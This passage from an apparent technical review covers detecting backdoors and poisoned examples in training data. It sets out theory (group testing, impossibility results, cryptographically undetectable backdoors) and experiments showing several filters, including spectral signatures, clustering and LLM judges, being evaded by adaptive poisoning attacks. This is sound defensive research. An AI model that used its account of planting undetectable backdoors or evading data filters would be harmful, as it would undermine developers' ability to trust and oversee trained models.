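The lower bound from the counting argument applies to every method that uses yes-or-no tests, including methods not yet invented. No experiment could establish a result that general. But the theorem assumes that the tests behave in a certain way, and only experiments can establish whether pooled training data behaves like pooled blood samples.

Group testing theory does fit one part of a data pipeline, the check for altered files. Aldridge and colleagues mention using group testing to find these files by comparing hashes of pools of files. One altered file changes the hash of every pool that contains it, however large the pool is, and repeating the calculation gives the same answer. About 170 stored hashes could therefore be enough to identify five altered files among 5,000.

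A training run gives a much weaker signal, because good data can dilute the effect of bad data. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports deleting 7,598 examples that three detectors had all flagged as mislabelled, just under 1% of the training set. The model's AUC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, fell by 0.0003 from about 0.79. That change is too small to read as a yes or a no. The test data also had wrong labels, which could have hidden some improvement.

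Giving an AI auditor many documents at once may cause a similar problem. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.0 Pro, an older Google model, could find errors that researchers had planted in documents. The model was unreliable on single documents. On large batches, its detection rate collapsed and it also reported errors that did not exist. It had to fetch each document from the web, so the collapse may have come from fetching many documents rather than from reading them together.

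The effect of dilution on the number of tests depends on its form. In the mildest case, each bad item in a pool goes unnoticed with a fixed probability ϑ, whatever the size of the pool. If k is small, the number of tests then grows as k log N / (1 − ϑ)². If ϑ were one half, about four times as many tests would be needed as with no dilution, but the number would still grow logarithmically with N.

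The number of tests no longer grows logarithmically with the number of sources if a test responds to the share of bad sources in the pool. Suppose a pool tests positive only when at least 1% of its sources are bad. If there is one bad source, a pool of more than 100 sources always tests negative. Covering each of N sources once then takes N/100 pools, which is 50 for 5,000 sources and 10,000 for a million. Binary splitting with perfect tests would take about 20 tests for a million sources.

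This kind of dilution should make a general loss of quality harder to detect. It should have much less effect on detecting backdoors, which clean text does little to hide, as long as the developer includes the trigger when testing each submodel.

Backdoors pose a different problem because one poisoned document achieves nothing by itself. *Poison Forensics* (2021) points out that part of a set of poisoned data is unlikely to produce the behaviour of the whole. Suppose 250 sources contain one poisoned document each. Pools designed to find 250 bad sources would contain fewer than one of them on average, and even 100 poisoned documents failed to create the gibberish backdoor. Every pool would therefore test negative, and elimination would clear all 250 sources. Pooling is much more likely to work if one source contains the whole set.

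Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), five runs on the same labelled pictures gave accuracies between 94.5% and 94.8%. Removing the examples that the paper's method flagged as wrong raised accuracy to at least 96.0% in every run, so the effect of a large group of errors is easy to detect. Judging from the spread of those five runs, reliably detecting a source that lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point would take about 20 runs with the source and 20 without.

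If each result flips at random with probability ρ, the best rate for rare bad items falls from 1 to 1 − h(ρ), where h(ρ) = −ρ log2 ρ − (1 − ρ) log2(1 − ρ). The lower bound of 55 tests roughly doubles when 11% of results are wrong, and rises to almost 1,900 when 40% are wrong. Reducing each result to yes or no also discards information. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* keeps the measured scores and fits a sparse regression to them, using about k log N submodels.

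Repeating a test averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct for a good source that often looks bad. Mazumdar and Mohajer, in *Group Testing with Unreliable Elements*, call such items pretenders. If there are k bad items and τ pretenders that each look bad in a fraction p of tests, the number of tests needed to find most of the bad items grows in proportion to k + pτ instead of k. With 5 bad sources and 100 pretenders that look bad a tenth of the time, the number of tests triples. The proof compares the true set of bad items only with alternatives that contain no pretenders, so it doesn't rule out mistaking a pretender for a bad item.

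Pooling also requires bad items to be rare. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that if at least 36.9% of items are bad, no method that is certain to find every bad item can beat testing items one at a time. Raw web text is far above that threshold, since Olmo 3's first filtering rules alone discarded most of it. Group testing can therefore help find a few poisoned sources, but only after ordinary filters have removed most of the low-quality data.

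### The price of one test

In the theorems, every test counts the same, whatever the size of the pool. But a person checking a pool of 800 documents has to read all 800, and training usually costs more on more data. In the example with 100 random pools, each pool holds about a sixth of the sources, so training on every pool means processing the equivalent of almost 17 full datasets. If each test cost as much as training Olmo 3 in full, even the minimum of 55 tests would cost about $150 million, compared with almost $14 billion for leaving out 5,000 sources one at a time.

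Submodels as small as the Olmo 3 team's would cut the price to a dollar or two per test, but each would train on only a sample of its pool, and sampling would leave out most of the poison. A pool with a sixth of six trillion tokens has one trillion, so a submodel trained on three billion of them would use 0.3% of the pool. If one source in the pool held 250 poisoned documents, the sample would include fewer than one of them on average.

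Federated learning avoids most of this computation because the tests can use models that contributors have already trained. Contributors train a shared model on their own data and send a server their updated models instead of the data. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) put 15 contributors into overlapping groups and tested the average of each group's models, so the server never had access to any one contributor's model. On image data with deliberately wrong labels, the method found most of the malicious contributors with few false alarms, and removing them made the attack much less successful. The researchers warn that if every group contains a malicious contributor, all the tests come back positive and the method flags everyone. Testing the 15 contributors one at a time would take only 15 tests, so the experiment supports using pools to protect privacy more than it supports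 logarithmic growth in the number of tests.

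## Mathematics: when bad data can be detected at all

The counts in the previous section assume a test that responds to bad data, even if it is sometimes wrong. Whether such a test exists depends on what the defender knows about the clean data, the trigger and the sources, and on how much of the training process the attacker controls.

### Triggers that look like ordinary features

An image classifier learns to use features such as pointed ears or a grassy background. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor trigger is one more such feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the correct "cat" labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained models more likely to answer "cat".

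Some triggers work even when no one has poisoned the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained on the original ImageNet label the photograph "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.

Suppose a defender receives a dataset in which many of the cats wear hats. An attacker may have added the hats, or the cats may have been wearing them when they were photographed. The dataset could be identical in both cases, so a program that looks only at the dataset would give the same answer in both and be wrong in one of them. To do better, the defender has to assume something about clean pictures or about attackers. Khaddaj and colleagues support this argument with demonstrations rather than a formal theorem.

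Existing defences rely on assumptions about the attack. Outlier detectors assume that poisoned examples look unusual in the model's internal representation. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, although it can be as large as a hat, or that poisoned examples don't improve the model's performance on clean ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence relies on can try to violate it.

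### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength using g(k), the model's average output on examples with that feature when exactly k training examples have it. The output measures how strongly the model favours the example's label. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more training example with the feature.

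The assumption is tied to the attack's success. Without poisoned examples the trigger does nothing, so g(0) is low. If p poisoned examples create a working backdoor, g(p) is high, so at least one of the p steps between them must be large. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and the defender would have as much reason to worry about it.

To find the strongest feature, the researchers train many submodels on random halves of the dataset. For each example, they fit a linear formula that predicts a submodel's output on that example from which training examples were present. The weights estimate how much each training example helps with each of the others. Poisoned examples all contain the same trigger, so they help one another a lot. The researchers prove that if the formulas are accurate enough and the trigger is sufficiently stronger than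 every other feature, the poisoned examples are the group with the highest total of mutual weights, after correcting for the group's effect on all other examples.

Finding that group exactly takes too long, so the detector starts from random groups, swaps examples in and out as long as the total rises, and scores each example by how often it ends up in a group.

The team tested the detector on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with between 1.5% and 10% of the pictures poisoned. Without a defence, models correctly classified between 11% and 76% of pictures containing the trigger. After the team deleted the 10% of examples with the highest scores (20% for one attack) and retrained, the share rose to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier defence did slightly better on pictures with the trigger in six of the eight attacks, but worse in the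 other two.

The detector's precision was low when few pictures were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, 750 of the 50,000 pictures were bad, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 pictures it deleted were good. It also took a lot of computation. The team trained 100,000 submodels for each attack, each on half the data, which meant processing about as many pictures as retraining the model 50,000 times with a different picture left out each time.

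For one attack, the assumption failed at first. The estimated strength ranked a poisoned picture above a clean one only 61% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the other seven. A random half of that dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, and the backdoor already worked so well with that many that adding another made no difference. The argument from g(0) and g(p) guarantees a large step somewhere, but not necessarily at the number of poisoned examples in the submodels' data. Using 30% of the data for each submodel solved the problem. However, diagnosing it required knowing which pictures were poisoned, and a defender doesn't know that.

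### No detector works against every attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a limit on detectors that decide whether a dataset is clean or partly poisoned. If the number of possible examples is unlimited, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than a coin flip.

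A finite case shows how the proof works. Suppose there are a trillion possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a billion of them at random and takes every poisoned example from that list. Only 0.1% of clean examples are on the list, so anyone who had it could easily tell clean from poisoned. To a defender without the list, each poisoned example looks like a random draw from the full trillion. The only clue is that poisoned examples start repeating sooner, because they come from a shorter list.

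With N examples and a secret list of M, the detector's probability of error is at least

½ × e^(−N²/(M − N))

For 1,000 examples and a list of a billion, this is 49.95%. Reducing the error to 10% takes at least 40,000 examples. These figures hold even if the whole dataset is poisoned, and collecting more clean examples for comparison doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the detector has full knowledge of the clean data.

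Real datasets have far more than a trillion possible examples. Pichler and colleagues calculate, based on every possible arrangement of pixels, that a universal detector for CIFAR-10 would need more than 10^3697 images. For Adult, a census dataset with about 49,000 records, it would need a billion. The CIFAR-10 figure is probably too high for real photographs, because they make up a tiny share of possible pixel arrangements.

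A more important limitation is that the proof doesn't require the poison to do harm. Every example on the secret list is one that the clean data could have contained. The theorem therefore shows that no detector can catch every possible change in the data, but a defender only needs to catch the harmful ones. The paper also gives a small example of a harmful change. The detector measures 150 points along a single line, and the attacker shifts and relabels about half of them without changing the distribution along that line. The classifier's decisions change, but the detector finds nothing unusual. This attack is tailored to one detector, so another might catch it.

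Universal detection is possible when there are very few distinct examples that could occur, because the defender can compare how often each one appears with how often it should. Even with only 100 possible examples, the formula for guaranteeing detection requires about 3.8 million data points when 10% of the data is poisoned and the permitted error is 10%.

The researchers conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the data or the attacker, and that its designers should expect attackers to adapt to it. They do not rule out detection altogether. They also observe that almost all published backdoor defences were tested only on backdoored models, so their false-alarm rates on clean models are unknown.

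### Filtering out poison and learning despite it

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that under certain assumptions, finding poisoned examples and training a model that is robust to them are nearly equivalent tasks. They study classifiers with two classes and an attacker who adds a trigger to examples of one class and gives them the other class's label. A model is robust if it still classifies inputs correctly when someone adds any of the allowed triggers.

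One direction is straightforward. If a filter removes enough poison and keeps nearly all the clean data, training for robustness on what is left gives a robust model.

For the other direction, a defender with a method for learning a robust model from poisoned data can use it to build a filter. The defender splits the dataset into two random halves, trains a robust model on each, and runs each model on the other half. The trigger doesn't change a robust model's prediction, so the model gives a poisoned example its true label instead of the attacker's. The defender deletes every example whose label differs from the model's prediction.

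Suppose 100,000 of a million training examples are poisoned, and the robust models have an error rate of 1%. If the dataset is large enough for the type of model, the proof guarantees with high probability that at most 6,000 poisoned examples remain and that the filter deletes at most 20,000 clean ones. The guarantee covers a model trained for robustness on the remaining data, but a model trained in the ordinary way might still learn a backdoor from 6,000 examples. If poison is so rare that robust training already fits the data well, the procedure returns the dataset unfiltered, so it can't be used to find 250 poisoned documents among 100 million.

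The earlier impossibility arguments do not apply to these results because the defender knows the full set of possible triggers, such as all pixel changes below a certain size, and knows that none of them changes the correct answer. The defender must also be able to train against all of them. No comparable list exists for web text, where a trigger could be any word, topic or style of writing.

Manoj and Blum also prove that whether a backdoor is possible depends on the model's memorization capacity, which is its room to learn arbitrary answers for inputs that never occur in clean data while still answering correctly on those that do. If this capacity is zero for the allowed triggers, no backdoor can meet their definition of success. If it is at least one, some fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, however much clean data the defender adds. This agrees with the gibberish experiments,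 in which 250 poisoned documents were enough at every dataset size.

### Corrupted examples and corrupted sources

If a defender pools all the data and an attacker can corrupt a fixed fraction of the examples, collecting more data may never bring the model's error down to the best achievable level. Suppose two rules for labelling examples disagree on 20% of inputs, and an attacker can alter 10% of the data. The attacker changes the labels on half of the disputed inputs. Whichever rule is correct, half of the disputed examples now support it and half support the other. A learner cannot tell which rule is right, however many examples it has, and if it picks the wrong one, it mislabels 20% of inputs.

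Keeping track of where the examples came from changes this. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) consider N sources with m examples each. The attacker can see all the data, knows the learning method, and can replace everything in a fraction α of the sources. They prove that a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error if α is less than half and each source provides enough data.

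Their method compares every pair of sources. The distance between two sources is the largest difference between a model's error on one and its error on the other, taken over all the models under consideration. The learner keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others, and trains on all the sources it keeps.

The proof assumes that most sources are honest. Honest sources all draw examples from the same distribution, so with enough data they are close to one another and the learner keeps them. The learner keeps a corrupted source only if it is close to at least one honest source. In that case no model's error differs much between the two, so training on the corrupted source does little damage.

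Let s(m) be the largest gap, over all the models, between a model's error on m honest examples and its true error. If k sources are honest, the final model's error exceeds the best possible by at most

2 × s(km) + 6α × s(m)

The first term comes from the limited total amount of honest data, and the second comes from not knowing which sources are honest. For many kinds of model, s(m) shrinks like 1/√m, so the table uses s(m) = 1/√m and leaves out constants and logarithms. In every row, 10% of the sources are corrupted.

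| Sources | Examples per source | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |

The last two rows both have 100 million examples in total, but the second term shrinks only with more data per source. An honest contributor who trained alone on 10,000 examples would have a bound of 0.02, so sharing data helps even though a tenth of the other contributors are malicious.

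Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that the improvement comes from using the source labels. Suppose the attacker can still corrupt only whole sources, but the learner merges all the data before training. With 10% of sources corrupted, in some cases there is more than a one in 20 chance that the error exceeds 1.4%, however much data each source supplies.

A further theorem shows that adding sources can't replace adding data to each one. For any learner, there are cases where the error exceeds α/(8m) with the same probability. With 10% corruption and 10,000 examples per source, this lower bound is about one in a million, far below the 0.006 in the table. The amount of data needed per source could therefore be much smaller than the upper bound suggests.

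The method assumes that honest sources share one distribution, which is a poor fit for the web. A recipe site and a physics forum can both be honest but very different, so the method could reject either as unusual. It would better suit contractors who label random batches from the same collection. Even then, it works only if the attacker controls fewer than half the sources, which is hard to ensure if anyone can open new accounts.

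The guarantee also concerns average error on clean data, which a backdoor is designed not to change. If 1% of a source's examples are poisoned, no model's error rate on that source changes by more than one percentage point. Two clean sources of 10,000 examples could differ by that much by chance, so the method would probably keep the poisoned source. The method is better suited to preventing a general loss of quality than to finding a few planted documents.

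The comparisons also take a lot of computing time. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 sources and about 12.5 million among 5,000, and each comparison requires a search over all possible models. The theorem covers only the number of examples the learner needs, not the computing time.

### Backdoors hidden by whoever trains the model

So far the defender has controlled the training. If someone else trains the model, it can contain a backdoor even when all the training data is clean, so checking the data can be useless. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. They prove that a dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the model approves it.

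The first construction uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature checker to the model, and the backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature. The bank could test the model on any number of inputs without finding one that triggers the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers accept that these "one-way functions" exist, although no one has proved it. Someone who examined the model's internals might still notice the checker.

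The second construction also withstands a full inspection of the model and its training data. It applies to a simple network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company runs the correct training program on the correct data but chooses the random numbers to contain a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can use it to reverse the model's answer. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

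This result covers certain networks with a single hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. An audit of the data can't rule out a backdoor in a model trained by an untrusted party. The bank would also need proof that the company ran the agreed program, and would have to supply or verify the random numbers itself.

### Backdoors that enter only through labels

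An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors whose trigger is a rule that many different inputs satisfy, such as a style of writing. Blocking the known inputs that set off the backdoor doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker can always write another, so the defender needs to work out the rule.

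Kaneko proves that the defender can learn the trigger rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The attacker's training run already learns the rule, because it starts with examples labelled according to the rule and produces a model that follows it. A defender with the same number of examples, each marked as a trigger or not, can run the same procedure and get a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard for any practical method to learn, the attacker can't install it through training on labelled examples either.

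Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned a model to give a fixed response to triggers, and the defender fine-tuned a copy of the original model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows the accuracy of each with 10,000 trigger examples; random guessing would be 50% accurate. The first two rows are ranges across the models, and the others are averages.

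| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of 16 numbers holds a large value | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers has a large remainder after division | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| The text has a certain sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| The text has a certain style | 79% | 80% |
| The text contains a telltale mix of words | 90% | 88% |

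Ordinary training can't learn the rule about a weighted sum. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but performed no better than chance on new ones. The other rules worked for the attacker, and the defender recovered them about equally well.

Kaneko's theorem is consistent with the one about the dishonest company because the attackers use different methods. The company writes its secret into the model directly or hides it in the random numbers, so the model never has to learn the rule from examples. In Kaneko's setting, the model gets all its information about the rule from the labels, and anyone with equivalent labels can learn the same thing. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover attackers who design the training inputs to carry the secret. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) likewise found in image experiments that attackers who control a model's parameters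 can plant backdoors that are harder to detect and remove than those planted through data alone.

The hard part for the defender is getting the labelled examples. Kaneko tried generating them with Piccolo, an existing program that searches a model for inputs that set off a backdoor. Each trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. With one or two strings, the generated examples were as useful as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact response that the backdoor produced, which a defender looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

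Searching the training data is no easier. To match an attacker who planted 250 documents among 100 million, the defender would have to find all 250, which means reading almost the whole dataset if documents are picked at random. Finding fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

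## Planted-poison experiments: screening the data before and during training

Defenders rarely have labelled examples of the poison they are looking for, but researchers can make their own. They add poisoned examples to a dataset they believe to be clean, then run a detector that has no access to the list of additions. The share of planted examples it flags is its recall, and the share of clean examples it flags is its false-positive rate. Most teams then delete the flagged examples, train a model on the rest and test whether the attack still works, because the few poisoned examples the detector misses may be enough to do harm.

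Precision in these experiments means little for real data, because it depends on how common the poison is, and the researchers choose how much to plant. Recall and the false-positive rate are more informative, as long as they don't also change with the amount of poison.

### Spectral signatures, step by step

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors in CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each of its ten classes. In one run, they added 250 pictures of aeroplanes that carried a small mark and the label "bird". A model trained on this data learns that the mark means "bird". Its later layers turn each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the numbers for marked aeroplanes differ from those for real birds. The detector looks for this difference as follows:

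1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Record the representation of every picture labelled "bird".
3. Subtract the average of these representations from each one.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Measure how far each picture lies along that direction, and square the distance to get its score.
6. Delete the pictures with the highest scores, do the same for the other classes, and train a new model on what is left.

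If r is a picture's representation, m the average for its class and v the direction of greatest variation, the picture's score is

((r − m) · v)²

Suppose that along the line between the two groups, the birds average 0 and the marked aeroplanes average 12, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average of all 5,250 pictures is then 0.57. The gap between the groups raises the variance along this line to about 7.5. If the variance in every other direction is 1, step 4 picks this line. A typical aeroplane scores (12 − 0.57)², or about 131, while a typical bird scores about 1. Even a bird three standard deviations from the birds' average, on the side away from the aeroplanes, scores only 13. The 250 aeroplanes therefore get the highest scores.

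The defender also has to decide how many pictures to delete. Tran and colleagues assume that the defender knows an upper limit on the amount of poison and deletes 1.5 times that number from each class. With a limit of 250, the defender deletes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. If the deleted pictures include all 250 poisoned ones, recall is 100% but precision is only 6.7%. Losing 7% of the clean pictures mattered little in the experiment, where accuracy stayed at its usual 92% to 93%.

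The table gives their main results with 250 poisoned pictures, ordered by how well the backdoor worked. Each percentage is the share of pictures containing the trigger that a model assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| Before filtering | Poisoned pictures missed, out of 250 | After filtering and retraining | Model trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
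| 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The detector missed the most poison where the backdoor was weakest, which makes sense because a model that responds strongly to the mark also gives marked pictures a more unusual representation. In the worst case, the 57 poisoned pictures it missed were too few to create a working backdoor.

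Li and colleagues class this as a defence that acts before training, but it first needs a full training run on the suspect data. When Tran and colleagues applied the same calculation directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. The defence therefore requires two training runs plus a calculation that grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples.

The signal weakens as clean data is added. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, and let σ² be the largest variance of either group, clean or poisoned, in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. The theorem therefore requires a distance of about 11σ for 250 poisoned pictures among 5,250, and about 155σ for 250 in a class of a million. The method may work at shorter distances, but a fixed number of poisoned examples contributes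 less to the variance of a larger dataset.

The method can also fail for reasons other than rarity. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on a different kind of poison, with 100 poisoned pictures among 800, and limited the search to the poisoned class. For most pairs of classes tested, none of the 135 pictures the detector flagged was poisoned, and in the best case it found almost half the poison. The model's representations of poisoned and clean pictures were too similar to separate.

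### Clusters, rescaling and random cuts

Activation clustering uses similar representations but groups them instead of scoring them. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a model on the suspect data and record the last hidden layer's output for each example. They then reduce these outputs to fewer dimensions and split each class into two clusters.

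The method splits each class into two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender has to decide whether a split indicates poisoning. In experiments on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, over 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the legitimate ones, while clean classes split roughly in half. A small, well-separated cluster is therefore suspicious. To check it, the defender can train a new model without that cluster and see how the model labels the excluded examples.

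A person can also judge a whole cluster at a glance by viewing its images in a mosaic. The team's mosaic of one suspicious cluster labeled "speed limit" showed stop signs with sticky notes on them. Ten classes need only 20 mosaics, however many examples they contain.

The method assumes that less than half of a class is poisoned and that the poisoned examples form a separate cluster. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that no such cluster forms when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10. The method would probably also miss very rare poison, because splitting a million examples into two clusters is unlikely to isolate 250 poisoned ones.

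SPECTRE addresses a weakness of spectral signatures, which can pick the wrong direction if clean examples vary a lot for some other reason. Suppose differences in lighting gave the birds a variance of 20 in another direction, compared with the 7.5 caused by the poison. The detector would then score the pictures by their lighting. SPECTRE first estimates how much clean examples vary in each direction, using statistics that a few outliers can't distort much, and rescales the data to make this variation equal in every direction. The variance from lighting falls to 1, and the direction associated with the poison now has the largest variance.

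SPECTRE assumes the variation in clean data can be estimated accurately while the poison is still present. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), it separated poisoned from clean images in a house-number dataset but not in CIFAR-10, even though the researchers limited its search to the poisoned class.

An isolation forest cuts the data at random places until each example is on its own. Unusual examples tend to need fewer cuts, so the average number of cuts serves as a score. Using this score to find poison assumes that poisoned examples are few and unlike everything else in the dataset, including one another.

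### Watching what the model learns first

A defender can also track how quickly each example's loss falls during training as the model gets better at predicting it. Mislabelled examples often keep a high loss for longer, because the rest of the data contradicts their labels. Confident learning, a method for finding label errors, relies on a similar disagreement between model and label. The loss on backdoored examples can instead fall quickly, since a trigger that always comes with the same answer is easy to learn. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) mentions a defence that identifies backdoored examples early in training, then reverses their effect by adjusting the model to predict them worse.

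A filter that removes only high-loss examples can therefore miss nearly all the poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test of such a filter after a language model had been fine-tuned for two passes over a poisoned dataset. The researchers measured the probability that a random poisoned example had a higher loss than a random clean one, which would be 0.5 if loss did not distinguish the two. On three datasets it was 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000.

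Removing the examples with the *lowest* loss would have worked extremely well. But a defender who doesn't know what kind of bad data to expect can't tell which end of the loss ranking to remove, and removing both ends would discard a lot of good data.

The same researchers tried a common check for odd trigger words, which uses an older language model, GPT-2, to find improbable text. With a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the check found 2.8% of one kind of poison and none of another, which is worse than flagging 5% of the examples at random.

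### Attackers who know about the filter

Many planted-poison experiments use attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested attacks that were. They used two simple text classifiers, one that recognises spam and one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Five detectors screened the training data. Some measured an example's distance from its class average or its nearest neighbours, and others used its loss or checked for unusual directions of variation.

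The team's own attacks got past these detectors, although none of the older attacks they tried did. With 3% poisoned data, these new attacks raised the spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and the review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

A real attacker would have a harder time, because the attacker in the experiment knew the clean training data, the defender's training method and even the test questions. The attack also aimed to lower overall accuracy, which a defender with trusted test data would notice. The experiment still shows that a filter's success against older attacks is a poor guide to its success against an attacker who adapts. Koh and colleagues point out that anomaly detectors are well suited to independent errors, but an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples so that each one looks normal.

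### Screening text for language models

Much of the text used to train language models has no class labels, so a detector can't compare each example with others in its class. Defenders instead check for words that are much more common than in a reference dataset, or use a language model as a judge to flag suspicious examples. They can also convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and run an outlier detector on the embeddings. Another option is to have a model paraphrase every example, in the hope of destroying the poison without having to find it.

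Draganov and colleagues tested all of these, and the simpler checks worked well on standard attacks. For a backdoor with an unusual trigger word, both the word-frequency check and the judge caught every poisoned example. The word-frequency check had no false positives and the judge had 6% false positives, although some of the examples it wrongly flagged contained other bad behaviour. When given a description of the attack, a judge also caught all the poison in four other datasets and flagged almost nothing else. The word-frequency check was less reliable, catching all the poison in one of the two datasets where the team tried it and none in the other.

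The results were very different for the team's own attack, which uses ordinary-looking short answers to bias a model toward a chosen target. A judge given a full description of the attack, including the target, flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The word-frequency check flagged 4% to 5%, not much more than it wrongly flagged in clean data.

The team then trained GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, on the data that remained after each defence, and asked it to name its favourites. The table shows how often it named the attacker's target, across four targets. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

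| Defence | Average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting 10% of examples at random (control) | 60% | 36–78% |
| Word frequency, compared with a standard dataset | 63% | 36–84% |
| Word frequency, compared with a clean version of the same dataset | 61% | 34–84% |
| Judge without details of the attack | 54% | 34–74% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 50% | 32–68% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 33% | 22–52% |
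| Activation clustering | 50% | 30–64% |
| Spectral signatures | 63% | 36–78% |
| SPECTRE | 58% | 36–82% |
| Isolation forest | 57% | 32–76% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the same poison | 32% | 0–56% |

Each result for a single target comes from about 50 questions, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. Paraphrasing and the trained classifier roughly halved the average effect. The classifier eliminated the effect for one target, but a real defender wouldn't have examples of the poison to train it on. None of the 11 defences, including the random control, consistently stopped the attack.

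Outlier detectors search for an unusual minority, and these datasets had none because every example was poisoned, which makes the detectors' failure less surprising. In a separate experiment, half the data was clean and the model's preference appeared only after a trigger. The fully informed judge and paraphrasing failed there too, but the team didn't report results for the outlier detectors.

Questioning the finished model was more successful in the simpler case, where the planted preference did not depend on a trigger. A second model, acting as judge, found something odd in all the answers from models with this kind of preference, compared with 30% for a clean model. The judge did much worse when the preference depended on a trigger.

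### A hundred poisoned examples among five thousand

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested a mixture closer to what a developer might receive from the public, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones. The poison made the fine-tuned model more likely to reveal questions that other people had contributed. The researchers tried three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge, and compared them using the F1 score:

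F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Its formula leaves out clean examples that the detector doesn't flag, so a detector can't get a high score just because most of the data is clean.

The best F1, 0.378, came from CVDD, a detector that learns what normal text looks like, run on the responses alone. It flagged about 103 examples, of which about 38 were poisoned, for a precision of 37% and a recall of 39%. Flagging the same number at random would give an F1 of about 0.02. But CVDD missed about 60 poisoned examples, and in several of the team's experiments, 50 did about as much harm as 100.

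The researchers ran each anomaly detector on the instructions, the responses and the two together. Five of the ten combinations, counting the judge as one, found no poison. The judge assessed whether each example was relevant, safe and respectful of privacy. It caught 4% of the poison, and the examples it flagged were no more likely to be poisoned than examples picked at random.

Counting repeated instructions might also have exposed the poison, although benign datasets contain repeats too. After the researchers removed duplicates, one detector flagged 2% of the remaining instructions, with a recall of 40% and a precision of 2%. These published figures imply that there were only about five distinct poisoned instructions.

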